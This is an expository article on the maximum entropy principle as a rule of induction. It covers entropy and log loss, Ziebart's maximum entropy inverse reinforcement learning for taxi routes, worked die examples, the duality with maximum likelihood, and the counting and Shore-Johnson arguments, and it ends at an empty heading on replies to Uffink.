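# The maximum entropy principle as a rule of induction: Ziebart's inverse reinforcement learning and the link to Occam's razor

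## Entropy, overfitting and learning a reward from behaviour

The maximum entropy principle is a rule of induction, or reasoning from limited evidence to a wider conclusion. When many probability distributions fit the evidence, the rule is to choose the one with the highest entropy, roughly the one that spreads its probability most evenly. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the principle in 1957, and statisticians and computer scientists have since used it well outside physics. In an influential application, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to infer what Pittsburgh taxi drivers care about from the routes they drove.

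People often also claim that the principle is a form of Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer simple explanations, and that it guards against overfitting, in which a statistical model fits accidental features of its data.

### Entropy, relative entropy and log loss

Entropy starts from surprise. If an outcome x had probability p(x), the surprise at seeing it is −log p(x). The logarithm is the natural one throughout, which makes the unit the nat. A certain outcome carries no surprise, and surprise grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The reason for using a logarithm is that it makes surprise additive: the probability of two independent events is the product of their separate probabilities, so the surprise of the pair is the sum. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprise of outcomes drawn from it:

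H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

For a fair coin, both outcomes have surprise log 2, so the entropy is 0.693 nats. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, heads has a surprise of 0.105 and tails a surprise of 2.303, and the average weighted by probability is 0.325 nats. A fair die has six equally likely faces, so its entropy is log 6, or 1.792 nats. With n possible outcomes, the entropy is at most log n, and only the uniform distribution reaches this maximum. The minimum is zero, which is the entropy of a two-headed coin.

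Often the distribution somebody believes in is not the one that generates the outcomes. Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra average surprise that results from expecting q when outcomes follow p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

Someone who assumes the 0.9 coin is fair has an average surprise of 0.693 nats per toss. The lowest achievable average is 0.325, so the relative entropy is 0.368 nats. The opposite mistake, expecting 0.9 from a fair coin, gives a larger relative entropy of 0.511 nats. Relative entropy is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the order of the two distributions.

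Log loss uses the same quantity to score forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability q(x) to the outcome x that occurred receives a loss of −log q(x). If outcomes follow p, the average loss is H(p) + D(p‖q). The forecast does not affect the entropy H(p). The divergence D(p‖q) is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so average log loss is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution.

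The proof uses the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which holds for any positive number t, with equality only at t = 1. We set t = q(x)/p(x), multiply by p(x), and sum over the outcomes that can occur. The left side becomes −D(p‖q), and the right side becomes the sum of q(x) minus 1, which is at most zero. D(p‖q) is therefore at least zero, with equality only when q = p. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a penalty with this property strictly proper. A forecaster who wants to minimise the average penalty does best by stating an honest belief.

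Log loss gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigned zero probability to something that then happens. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares this to a gambler who stakes the whole bank on the wrong outcome and goes bankrupt. Log loss and betting are also linked mathematically. If a gambler has the correct probabilities and bets to maximise long-run growth, the expected logarithm of the bank's growth factor is the relative entropy between the gambler's probabilities and the bookmaker's. Against a bookmaker who prices the 0.9 coin as fair, this is 0.368 nats per toss, or typical growth of about 44%.

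### Fitting a sample and predicting new data

In practice the true distribution is unknown and there is only a sample. An obvious approach is to choose the distribution with the lowest average log loss on that sample. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, this is maximum likelihood, the most popular method of statistical estimation. It can fail badly on new data. A fair coin tossed three times will show three heads one time in eight. Maximum likelihood then sets the probability of heads to 1, which gives zero log loss on the sample but an infinite loss the first time the coin lands tails.

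This is a small example of overfitting. The model fits accidents of the sample, so it does well on the data used to fit it and worse on new data. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's average loss on its sample and its expected loss over the whole population the sample came from. Nobody observes the population, so researchers hold back some data and test the model on that. According to the textbook, the test result is only an estimate, and reusing the same test data or a shift in the population can make it unreliable.

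By the law of large numbers, a model's average loss on a large sample will be close to its expected loss. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, points out that this holds for a model fixed in advance, whereas a learner picks the model after looking at the data. One of the paper's examples is software that must decide which pictures from an underwater camera show a seabass. Suppose the learner has ten labelled pictures and searches among 1,000 classifiers that ignore the pictures and assign labels by coin flip. Any particular classifier has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is about 62%. More often than not, then, the search will find a classifier that makes no mistakes on the sample but is wrong half the time on new pictures.

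Using more data or searching a less flexible set of models narrows the gap. Regularisation also narrows it, by adding a penalty or loosening a constraint to stop the model from fitting its sample exactly.

In the classical picture, error on new data falls as models become more complex, then rises as they begin to overfit. Recent work on very large models complicates this picture, because the error can fall a second time when a model has far more parameters than data points. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) separates benign cases, in which a model fits its sample perfectly and still predicts well almost everywhere, from tempered cases, in which the perfect fit does some damage, and catastrophic cases, in which the predictions are wrong everywhere. A perfect fit is therefore only a warning sign. The overfitting that matters for the maximum entropy principle is worse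 performance on new data.

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of the hypotheses that fit the evidence. It has several precise versions that define simplicity differently, so anyone who claims that maximum entropy "is" Occam's razor has to say which version they mean. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) says that serious questions remain about the razor's definition, usage and justification. Sterkenburg offers a justification based on learning theory, and holds that nobody in philosophy or machine learning had spelled one out before.

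### A driver as a decision process

Ziebart applies the maximum entropy principle to behaviour, for which the standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list its components: states, actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), and a reward for each step. An MDP also has a time limit, a discount factor (a number that makes later rewards count for less), or both. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

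In a model of a driver crossing a city, the state is the stretch of road the car is on, and the actions are the turns available at the next junction. The trip ends at the destination. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the road network around Pittsburgh this way, with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 possible transitions at intersections as actions. They treated the network as deterministic, so a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left. Real traffic is less predictable, and their method needs changes when chance plays a larger part.

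A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A path is the resulting sequence of states and actions. Its probability is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at every step by the policy's probability for the action taken and the probability that this action leads to the next state. On roads where each action always leads to the same next state, the last factor is always 1. If a driver goes straight on at one junction with probability 0.8, turns right at the next with probability 0.5 and goes straight on at a third with probability 0.9, the probability of that route is 0.36.

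The reward expresses what the driver wants. Each path has features, which are numerical facts about it such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and the simplest assumption is that the total reward is a weighted sum of them:

reward(path) = θ·f(path)

Here f(path) is the list of features and θ is the list of weights. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features, which described road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. Since driving is mostly a burden, we would expect most of the weights to be negative. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. Rawat and Rust (2026) observe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a policy generally picks the same best action every time it is in a given state. Actual drivers vary a good deal, which is one reason to describe them with probabilities.

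### Inferring the reward

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and tries to infer the reward it was serving. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the problem. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave a practical motive with the example of driving, where people can show what they want far more easily than they can write down how to trade one consideration against another.

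A learned reward that penalizes left turns and slow roads also applies in a part of town the driver never visited, where copying the driver's past turns is of little help. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used this approach to fit a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, improving the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. They know of no larger published application.

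The trouble is that behaviour does not determine the reward. Suppose a driver has just two routes to choose from. Route A has nine miles of motorway, one mile of local road and two left turns. Route B has five miles of local road and six left turns. The driver takes A. Here are six sets of weights and the total reward each one gives:

| Weight per motorway mile, local mile, left turn | Route A | Route B | Best route |
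|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −2, −0.5 | −12 | −13 | A |
| −2, −4, −1 | −24 | −26 | A |
| −1, −3, 0 | −12 | −15 | A |
| 1, 0, 0 | 9 | 0 | A |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | either |
| −1, −1, 0 | −10 | −5 | B |

The observation rules out only the last row. The first and second rows describe the same driver in different units. In the third row the driver does not mind left turns, and in the fourth the driver merely enjoys motorways. The row of zeros also fits, because an all-zero reward gives every route the same score and so makes every behaviour optimal.

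A large enough sample of trips would cure overfitting, but it would not determine the driver's weights θ uniquely. If the driver is choosing optimally, each choice implies that θ·f(chosen path) is at least as large as θ·f(alternative path). Setting every weight to zero satisfies all such inequalities, however many trips are observed, and doubling any set of weights that satisfies them gives another that does. Ziebart and colleagues therefore call recovering a driver's exact weights ill-posed, meaning that the data do not fix a unique answer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

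Nor is it enough to ban the zeros. Assign an arbitrary number to every place on the map, and at each step add to the reward the number for the place the driver reaches, minus the number for the place the driver leaves. Over a whole trip the additions cancel except for the first and last, so every route between the same two points gains the same amount and the ranking of routes stays as it was. The step-by-step rewards may now look nothing like the originals. (With discounting, the same trick works once the number for the next place carries the discount factor.)

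Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer note that changes of scale and cancelling additions never alter which policy is optimal, as long as the environment stays the same. Other differences do alter it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. If no toll road was available on any observed trip, the weight on tolls could be anything, and the fitted reward would be useless for predicting how drivers respond to a new toll. Even cancelling additions can change the optimal policy once the environment changes. Rawat and Rust show that two rewards that produce the same behaviour under one set of transition probabilities can produce different behaviour under another, as when a diversion changes where a turn leads. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) conclude that a transport planning model can reproduce the paths people take without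 recovering their preferences.

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so every IRL method needs a rule for choosing among them. Ng and Russell favoured the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Ziebart and colleagues worked with distributions over paths, and many of these can fit the evidence too. If trips in a sample average six miles of motorway, every trip may have had six, or half may have had twelve and half none. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the highest entropy. Is this a sound rule for choosing among distributions or rewards that fit the evidence, and does it do what a preference for simplicity is meant to do?

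## How the maximum entropy principle picks a distribution

### From equal chances to highest entropy

The maximum entropy principle extends an older rule for cases of complete ignorance, which gives all possibilities the same probability when there is no reason to prefer any of them. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace stated this rule as the principle of insufficient reason. *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* notes the contrast with Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, that nothing happens without a reason. For an unfamiliar die, Laplace's rule gives each face a probability of one sixth. But it provides no way to use partial evidence, such as an average over many throws that shows the die is unfair but not in what way.

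Physicists had a method for one problem of this kind. A gas has too many molecules to track, but its average energy is easy to measure. In 1902 Josiah Willard Gibbs fixed the average energy and chose, from all the distributions with that average, the one with the lowest average logarithm of probability, which is also the one with the highest entropy. According to *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, the method was attractive partly because fixing expected values gives formulas that are much easier to calculate with than fixing the actual values. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, writes that Gibbs never clearly explained why this quantity should be minimised, so the procedure looked arbitrary, and physicists argued over it for sixty years despite its practical success.

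In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, arrived at the same formula while studying communication. He used it to measure uncertainty, and showed that no other function satisfied a short list of conditions such a measure might obey. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, recounts that Jaynes came across this work in the Princeton library as a graduate student in statistical mechanics and was stunned by it. If entropy measures uncertainty in general, then Gibbs's method need not be limited to gases. In 1957 Jaynes proposed that all reasoning from partial information should use the distribution that has "the maximum entropy subject to whatever is known". When only the possible outcomes are known, this is the uniform distribution, so Laplace's rule is a special case.

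### What "maximally noncommittal" means

Jaynes described the resulting distribution as maximally noncommittal about everything except the stated information. Entropy is average surprise, and a regularity in the outcomes makes them less surprising to anyone who knows about it. A distribution with less than the maximum entropy the constraints allow therefore has some regularity that the constraints do not require.

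*A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing* (Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra, 1996) uses the example of an expert who always translates the English word "in" as one of five French phrases. With no other information, each phrase gets a probability of one fifth. Suppose a sample then shows that the expert chooses "dans" or "à" half the time. The highest-entropy distribution gives a quarter to each of these two and a sixth to each of the other three. Giving 0.4 to "dans" and 0.1 to "à" would fit the evidence equally well, but it would imply a four-to-one preference for "dans" that the evidence doesn't support.

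The regularity can also be a connection between events. Suppose the only information about two coins is that each lands heads half the time. The maximum entropy distribution gives a quarter to each of the four joint outcomes, which makes the coins independent, and its entropy is 1.386 nats. If the coins always match, each can still land heads half the time, but the entropy is then only 0.693 nats. Jaynes says more generally that when the information concerns only individual trials, adding a correlation between trials lowers the entropy and amounts to "introducing new arbitrary assumptions".

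The maximum entropy distribution is "noncommittal" only in the technical sense that any other distribution with the same expected values has lower entropy. Someone who adopts it for the two coins still takes a definite position, and will bet at even odds on whether they match. The definition doesn't settle whether having the highest entropy is a good reason to adopt a distribution, but Jaynes and others have offered several arguments that it is.

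The rule also needs testable information. Jaynes calls information testable if, for any proposed distribution, there is a procedure to determine whether the distribution agrees with it. "The average is 4.5" is testable, and so is "there is at least a 90% probability that the value exceeds 10". A report that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the value might exceed 100 is not testable. Most applications use constraints on expected values, for which the solution has a simple form.

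### Deriving the solution

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes x and several features fₖ, each with a stated expected value Fₖ. The maximum entropy principle picks the distribution p that maximises the entropy H(p), subject to Σ p(x) = 1 and Σ p(x) fₖ(x) = Fₖ for every feature k.

The standard technique is the method of Lagrange multipliers. Take the amount by which a distribution misses each constraint, multiply it by an unknown number (the multiplier), and add the result to the entropy:

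L = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + α[Σ p(x) − 1] + Σₖ θₖ[Σ p(x) fₖ(x) − Fₖ]

For a distribution that meets the constraints, all the added terms are zero and L is simply the entropy. The next step is to look for a point where L is flat, meaning that a small change in any one probability makes no difference to first order. Differentiating with respect to a single p(x) and setting the result to zero gives

−log p(x) − 1 + α + θ·f(x) = 0

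So log p(x) equals θ·f(x) plus a constant that is the same for every outcome, and p(x) is proportional to exp(θ·f(x)). The constant has to make the probabilities sum to 1, which leaves only one possibility:

p(x) = exp(θ·f(x)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(x))

Distributions of this form make up an exponential family. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that its parameters are the Lagrange multipliers of the original problem. An exponential is always positive, so the problem needed no separate constraint to rule out negative probabilities. One more unit of feature k, with the other features unchanged, multiplies an outcome's probability by exp(θₖ). The exponent θ·f(x) is the same kind of weighted sum as the reward of a driver's route.

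Z, which physicists call the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to 1. It also gives the equations for the weights θ. Differentiating log Z with respect to θₖ gives Σ fₖ(x) exp(θ·f(x)) / Z(θ), which is the expected value of feature k under p. The right weights therefore make each derivative equal to the stated value Fₖ. These equations rarely have a closed-form solution, so in practice a computer finds the weights numerically.

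Differentiating a second time gives the variance of the feature. The variance is positive unless the feature has the same value for every outcome, so raising θₖ always raises the expected value of feature k. With one feature, at most one weight therefore gives the right average. The same holds with several features, provided none is a combination of the others. *Connecting max-entropy with computational geometry, LP and SDP* (2026) states that the map from weights to expected values is then one-to-one.

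The argument so far shows only that L is flat at the exponential solution. Martin, in *The maximum entropy state*, complains that the literature generally stops here, although Lagrange multipliers alone cannot prove that the point is a maximum. The method finds only points where the derivatives exist, and the entropy has no finite derivative where a probability is zero. In principle, then, the true maximum could be a distribution that gives some outcome zero probability.

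Relative entropy settles the matter. Let p be the exponential solution and r any other distribution that meets the same constraints. Since log p(x) = θ·f(x) − log Z(θ), the average of −log p(x) when outcomes follow r is log Z(θ) − θ·F. This depends on r only through its expected values, and r and p share those. The average must therefore be the same when outcomes follow p, in which case it is H(p). Subtracting H(r) gives

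D(r‖p) = H(p) − H(r)

The entropy of p exceeds that of any other distribution that satisfies the constraints by exactly the relative entropy from that distribution to p. Relative entropy between two different distributions is always positive, so p is the unique maximum.

There is one kind of exception, at the extremes. If the stated average roll of a die is exactly 6, the only distribution that fits puts all its probability on the six. No finite weight produces this distribution, though large enough weights come arbitrarily close to it. If the stated average is 7, no distribution fits, so the principle can't be used to pick one.

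### Jaynes's die

Jaynes gave the best-known example in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, quoted in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014). Someone has tossed a die a very large number of times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss.

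The only feature is the number of spots, so the solution is p(x) = exp(θx)/Z(θ) for x from 1 to 6, where only θ is unknown. Martin proves that a simple search always finds θ. The search starts at θ = 0, the fair die, whose average is 1 below the target. It divides this shortfall by 25, the square of the difference between the highest and lowest faces, and adds the result to θ, which becomes 0.04. It then computes the new average and corrects θ in the same way, repeating these steps until θ converges to 0.371, the value that Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* obtains with a standard root-finding program. Each face is therefore exp(0.371), or about 1.449, times as probable as the one below it.

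The table sets this solution beside a fair die and a third distribution that has the required average:

| | Fair die | Maximum entropy | Only 3 to 6, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.114 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.347 | 0.250 |
| Average roll | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.792 | 1.614 | 1.386 |

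The last distribution is even over the faces it allows, but it makes ones and twos impossible, which is a strong assumption to base on an average of 4.5. Its entropy is 0.227 nats below the maximum. The maximum entropy distribution keeps every face possible and shifts probability toward the higher faces just enough to reach the average.

Tilting the distribution lowers its entropy, and θ is the rate at which the maximum entropy falls as the required average rises. Raising the required average from 4.5 to 4.6 would lower the maximum entropy by about 0.04 nats. At an average of 3.5, θ is zero because a fair die already has that average, so the constraint changes nothing.

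Jaynes illustrates the effect of further information with Mr A, who knows the averages of two features, and Mr B, who also knows the average of a third. Mr B's maximum entropy cannot be higher than Mr A's, because he is choosing from a smaller set of distributions. If the third average is what Mr A would have predicted, the third feature's weight is zero and both men get the same distribution. Otherwise Mr A's prediction for that feature will be wrong, although he made no mistake with the information he had.

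The maximum entropy distribution may thus not match how the die actually behaves. If a full record of the tosses later showed no ones or twos, the average must have missed some fact about the die, and we would add that fact as a constraint. Jaynes thought the principle was most useful when its predictions failed like this, and took Gibbs as the example. By 1900 physicists knew that Gibbs's method gave the wrong heat capacities, and that the entropy of real systems was always lower than predicted. They inferred that classical mechanics was missing a constraint. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, one of the founding ideas of quantum theory.

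### The same answer from maximum likelihood

In Jaynes's problem, somebody supplies the average. More often, a statistician has a sample of outcomes x₁ to x_N and constrains each feature's average to equal its sample average. In that case, a different procedure leads to the same distribution.

Consider the whole exponential family built on the chosen features, one distribution q_θ for every possible set of weights, and look for the member with the lowest average log loss on the sample. This is maximum likelihood, restricted to the family. Since −log q_θ(x) = log Z(θ) − θ·f(x), the average log loss on the sample is

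log Z(θ) − θ·F

where F now stands for the sample averages. The rest of the sample has dropped out. Two samples of tosses that both average 4.5 give any member of this family the same log loss, even if one contains only fours and fives.

This expression has already appeared in the uniqueness proof, as the average of −log q_θ(x) under any distribution with expected values F. So for every distribution p that meets the constraints, and for every set of weights θ,

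log Z(θ) − θ·F = H(p) + D(p‖q_θ) ≥ H(p)

The log loss of any member of the exponential family is therefore at least as high as the entropy of any distribution that meets the constraints. For example, the fair die belongs to the family, with θ = 0, and its log loss on a sample averaging 4.5 is 1.792 nats. The uniform distribution on 3 to 6 meets the constraint and has an entropy of 1.386 nats. Choosing better weights lowers the log loss, and choosing a more even distribution that still meets the constraint raises the entropy, so both narrow the gap.

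The entropy of p equals the average log loss of q_θ when D(p‖q_θ) = 0, which means p and q_θ are the same distribution. That distribution must both meet the constraints and belong to the family, as the maximum entropy solution does. Its entropy and its average log loss on the sample are therefore equal, at 1.614 nats for the die. It has the highest entropy of any distribution that meets the constraints and the lowest log loss of any member of the family.

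Calculus gives the same result. The derivative of the log loss with respect to θₖ is the model's expected value for feature k minus the sample average, so it is zero exactly when the constraint on that feature holds. The second derivatives come from variances, so the log loss is convex in θ, and any point where all the first derivatives are zero minimizes it. *Inducing Features of Random Fields* gives a full proof, which also covers cases where no finite weights give the solution. The solution is then a limit of members of the family and may not belong to it.

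Mathematicians call a pair of problems related like this dual. This is very useful in practice because a computer can search over one weight per feature, without constraints, instead of searching over a probability for every outcome, subject to constraints. The Pittsburgh study used 22 features, so the computer has to find 22 weights instead of a probability for every possible route across the city.

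Berger and colleagues also see the duality as an added justification for the principle, because anyone unpersuaded by the appeal to uncertainty can accept the same distribution as the one that best accounts for the sample. It is the best only within the family, though. With no restriction, the distribution with the lowest log loss copies the sample's frequencies exactly. The maximum entropy solution differs from that copy because of the choice of features, and Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the principle does not make this choice. It only combines constraints, however they were chosen. The duality also means that any trouble maximum likelihood has with small samples will affect maximum entropy too.

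### Starting from somewhere other than uniform

Maximising entropy starts from the uniform distribution and departs from it only as far as the constraints require. Sometimes there is a better starting point. Suppose a player records only the total of two dice, and over many throws the total averages 9. Maximising entropy over the eleven possible totals, from 2 to 12, gives a total of 12 a probability of about 0.22. But there was no reason to expect the totals to be equally likely to begin with, because six of the 36 combinations make 7 and only one makes 12.

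The general version of the principle allows for this with a starting distribution q₀. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, describe q₀ as the default estimate, the distribution one would choose with no sample data at all. The rule is then to choose, from the distributions that meet the constraints, the one with the lowest relative entropy D(p‖q₀). The derivation goes through as before, with one extra factor in the answer:

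p(x) = q₀(x) exp(θ·f(x)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ q₀(x) exp(θ·f(x))

If q₀ is uniform over n outcomes, D(p‖q₀) = log n − H(p), so minimizing relative entropy is the same as maximizing entropy. An outcome with probability zero under q₀ keeps probability zero whatever the weights, so q₀ should assign zero only to impossible outcomes.

For the two dice, q₀ is the distribution of totals from fair dice. Requiring the total to average 9 then gives θ = 0.371 again, and a total of 12 has a probability of 0.12. Two independent dice like the one in Jaynes's problem, each averaging 4.5, give exactly the same distribution. Starting from a uniform distribution over totals nearly doubled the probability of a 12, purely because that distribution doesn't account for the number of ways the dice can produce each total.

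The duality survives as well. *Inducing Features of Random Fields* proves that the distribution closest to q₀ among those matching the sample averages is also the maximum likelihood member of the family built from q₀ and the features. The proof uses an identity that resembles Pythagoras's theorem, with relative entropy in the place of squared distance. If p* is the solution and p any distribution that meets the constraints, then

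D(p‖q₀) = D(p‖p*) + D(p*‖q₀)

If p is the distribution of the sample, the identity implies that moving from q₀ to p* lowers the average log loss on the sample by exactly D(p*‖q₀). For the single die with a uniform q₀, this relative entropy is 0.178 nats, so the log loss falls from 1.792 to 1.614.

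## Arguments for the principle: counting, consistency and worst-case prediction

Jaynes and later writers have offered three main reasons to believe or bet on the maximum entropy distribution. Almost every sample that meets the constraints has frequencies close to that distribution, rival rules give inconsistent answers to the same problem, and forecasters who use the distribution limit their worst-case loss. Each argument depends on a premise that critics dispute.

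### Counting the samples that fit

In the counting argument, we know only an average from a long run of trials. Many different sequences of outcomes would produce that average. We assume that they are all equally probable and work out what a typical one looks like.

Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, works through an example of five die throws that average 3.8, and so total 19. A six, a five, a four, a three and a one give this total and can appear in 120 orders. Four fours and a three also total 19, but can appear in only five orders. If every sequence is equally probable, the varied set is 24 times as probable as the repetitive one.

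For N throws in which face x has frequency f(x), the number of possible orders is

W = N! / [(N f(1))! × … × (N f(6))!]

When n is large, log n! is approximately n log n − n. Substituting this for each factorial gives

log W ≈ N log N − Σ N f(x) log[N f(x)] = N·H(f)

The number of sequences therefore grows as exp(N·H(f)), so a modest difference in entropy makes an enormous difference in the number of sequences. For 1,000 throws that average 4.5, the maximum entropy frequencies have an entropy of 1.614 nats, while equal numbers of threes, fours, fives and sixes have 1.386. About 10⁹⁶ times as many sequences have the first set of frequencies as the second.

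There are too few low-entropy sets of frequencies to make up for this. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, uses exact bounds on the number of sequences that share a set of frequencies f. For N throws of a die, this number is at most exp(N·H(f)) and at least exp(N·H(f)) divided by (N + 1)⁶. The number of possible sets of frequencies grows only as a power of N. For 1,000 throws there are about 8.5 trillion sets, but roughly 10⁷⁷⁸ sequences. As N increases, the exponential effect of a difference in entropy outweighs both the (N + 1)⁶ factor and the number of sets.

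Jaynes worked out how tight the concentration is in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (1979, reprinted 1989). Each sequence of N trials that meets the constraints has an entropy at or below the maximum. For large N, 2N times the shortfall approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose degrees of freedom are the number of outcomes minus the number of constraints minus one. For the die this is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and 95% of that distribution lies below 9.49. For 1,000 throws, 2N is 2,000, so about 95% of the sequences that average 4.5 fall short of the maximum by less than 9.49/2,000 = 0.0047 nats, which puts their entropy between 1.609 and 1.614 nats. In about the same share of sequences, sixes make up between 33% and 37% of the throws. The range of entropies shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so with 100,000 throws it would be a hundred times narrower.

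The counting is correct, but converting numbers of sequences into probabilities requires assuming that every sequence is equally probable in advance. This assumption applies Laplace's principle of insufficient reason to whole sequences instead of single faces, so someone who doubts that principle has no reason to accept the assumption.

The premise also fits Jaynes's own problem badly. If all sequences are equally probable, the die is fair and its throws are independent. A fair die would average 4.5 or more over 1,000 throws less than once in 10⁷⁷ attempts, so the reported average is overwhelming evidence against the premise. If all sequences of 1,001 throws are equally probable, the first thousand give no information about the last, and the probability of a six on the next throw is still one sixth. Jaynes asked about the next throw, but the maximum entropy figure of 0.347 is the probability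 that a throw picked at random from the existing record was a six. A LessWrong discussion, *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, makes the same objection with Jaynes's example of a "poorly informed robot" that gives every sequence of N coin tosses the probability 1/2ᴺ. However many heads the robot sees, it still expects heads half the time.

A defender can replace the premise with one that allows learning, and Porta Mana works out what the new premise would have to be. Suppose the die has unknown long-run frequencies g, and we give each possible g a prior weight proportional to exp(−L·D(g‖r)), where r is a reference distribution, such as a fair die, and L sets how firmly we expect the long-run frequencies to stay near r. If L is much larger than the number of throws, the prediction for the next throw stays at r, almost regardless of the reported average. If L is large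 but the number of throws is much larger, the prediction is the maximum entropy distribution (or, for a non-uniform r, the distribution with the lowest relative entropy to r). If L is small, the prediction is a blend of many distributions that have the reported average.

This saves the answer for the next toss, but it makes maximum entropy an approximation to ordinary probability theory with one particular prior, which already favours high-entropy frequencies. Whether to use that prior depends on what we know about the die.

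The form of the entropy also depends on how the sequences arise. If the throws are independent but the faces are not equally probable, the same reasoning leads to relative entropy instead of entropy. Korbel notes that if trials depend on each other or on their history, the number of sequences can follow a different formula, whose logarithm gives a different entropy. The argument is therefore strongest in physics, where there may be good grounds for a particular way of counting. It is much weaker for taxi routes, because drivers do not choose at random from every possible route across Pittsburgh.

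### Consistency requirements

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson published an argument that does without sequences and without any interpretation of entropy as uncertainty. They supposed that a rule for choosing distributions works by maximising some function, then listed requirements that any reasonable rule should satisfy. In the version that Jizba and Korbel (2018) give in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, there are five:

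- The rule gives a single answer.
- Relabelling the outcomes changes only the labels. If someone repaints the faces of a die, each probability stays with its face.
- It makes no difference whether we treat separate groups of outcomes one at a time or all at once. Information about how often a low roll is a one instead of a two should not change the relative probabilities of a five and a six.
- It makes no difference whether we treat independent information about separate systems separately or jointly. Given one average for a red die and another for a blue die, we can analyse each die alone or the pair together.
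- With no information, the answer is the uniform distribution.

Shore and Johnson claimed to have proved that only one rule satisfies such requirements, namely maximising Shannon's entropy or some function that always has its maximum in the same place. (They treated relative entropy too, and in 1983 they published a correction. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation*…", added an axiom for the discrete case: if the starting distribution already agrees with the new information, it should not change.)

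If the proof works, anyone who prefers another rule has to reject one of these requirements. The first three narrow the choice to functions that add up one term for each outcome, and the fourth excludes most of the remaining alternatives. Suppose we know only that each of two coins lands heads 70% of the time. The highest-entropy distribution gives 0.49 to two heads, 0.21 to each mixed result and 0.09 to two tails, so the coins are independent. Another rule, minimising the sum of the squared probabilities, also favours even distributions and gives a uniform one when there is no information. For the two coins, it gives 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05. Each coin still lands heads 70% of the time, but the two now differ on half of all tosses, up from 42%. Shore and Johnson's proof excludes this rule because the rule makes the coins dependent even though the information doesn't connect them.

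Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, objected that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. The fourth requirement concerns the answers for each system, and the sum-of-squares rule satisfies it by giving 70% heads for each coin whether we treat the coins separately or together. But the proof also requires the joint distribution to make the coins independent whenever the information about them is separate. Jizba and Korbel point out that systems may be connected even when we have no information about a connection.

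Without this extra demand, Uffink found that a whole family of rules survives. Each one maximises

U_s(p) = (Σ p(x)^s)^(1/(1−s))

for some positive number s. A larger s gives more weight to the more probable outcomes. At s = 2 the rule is the sum-of-squares rule. The formula is undefined at s = 1, but as s approaches 1 it approaches exp(H(p)), which has its maximum in the same place as Shannon's entropy. The other members give the same answers as the Rényi and Tsallis entropies, two generalisations of entropy that some physicists use for strongly correlated systems.

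The choice of s matters even for a single die. If the average roll is 4.5, s = 2 gives probabilities that rise in equal steps from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six. Shannon's entropy gives probabilities that rise by equal ratios, from 0.054 to 0.347. If the average is above about 4.67, the s = 2 rule gives ones a probability of zero, although they are still possible. Shannon's entropy gives an outcome zero probability only when the constraints require it.

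### Replies to Uffink

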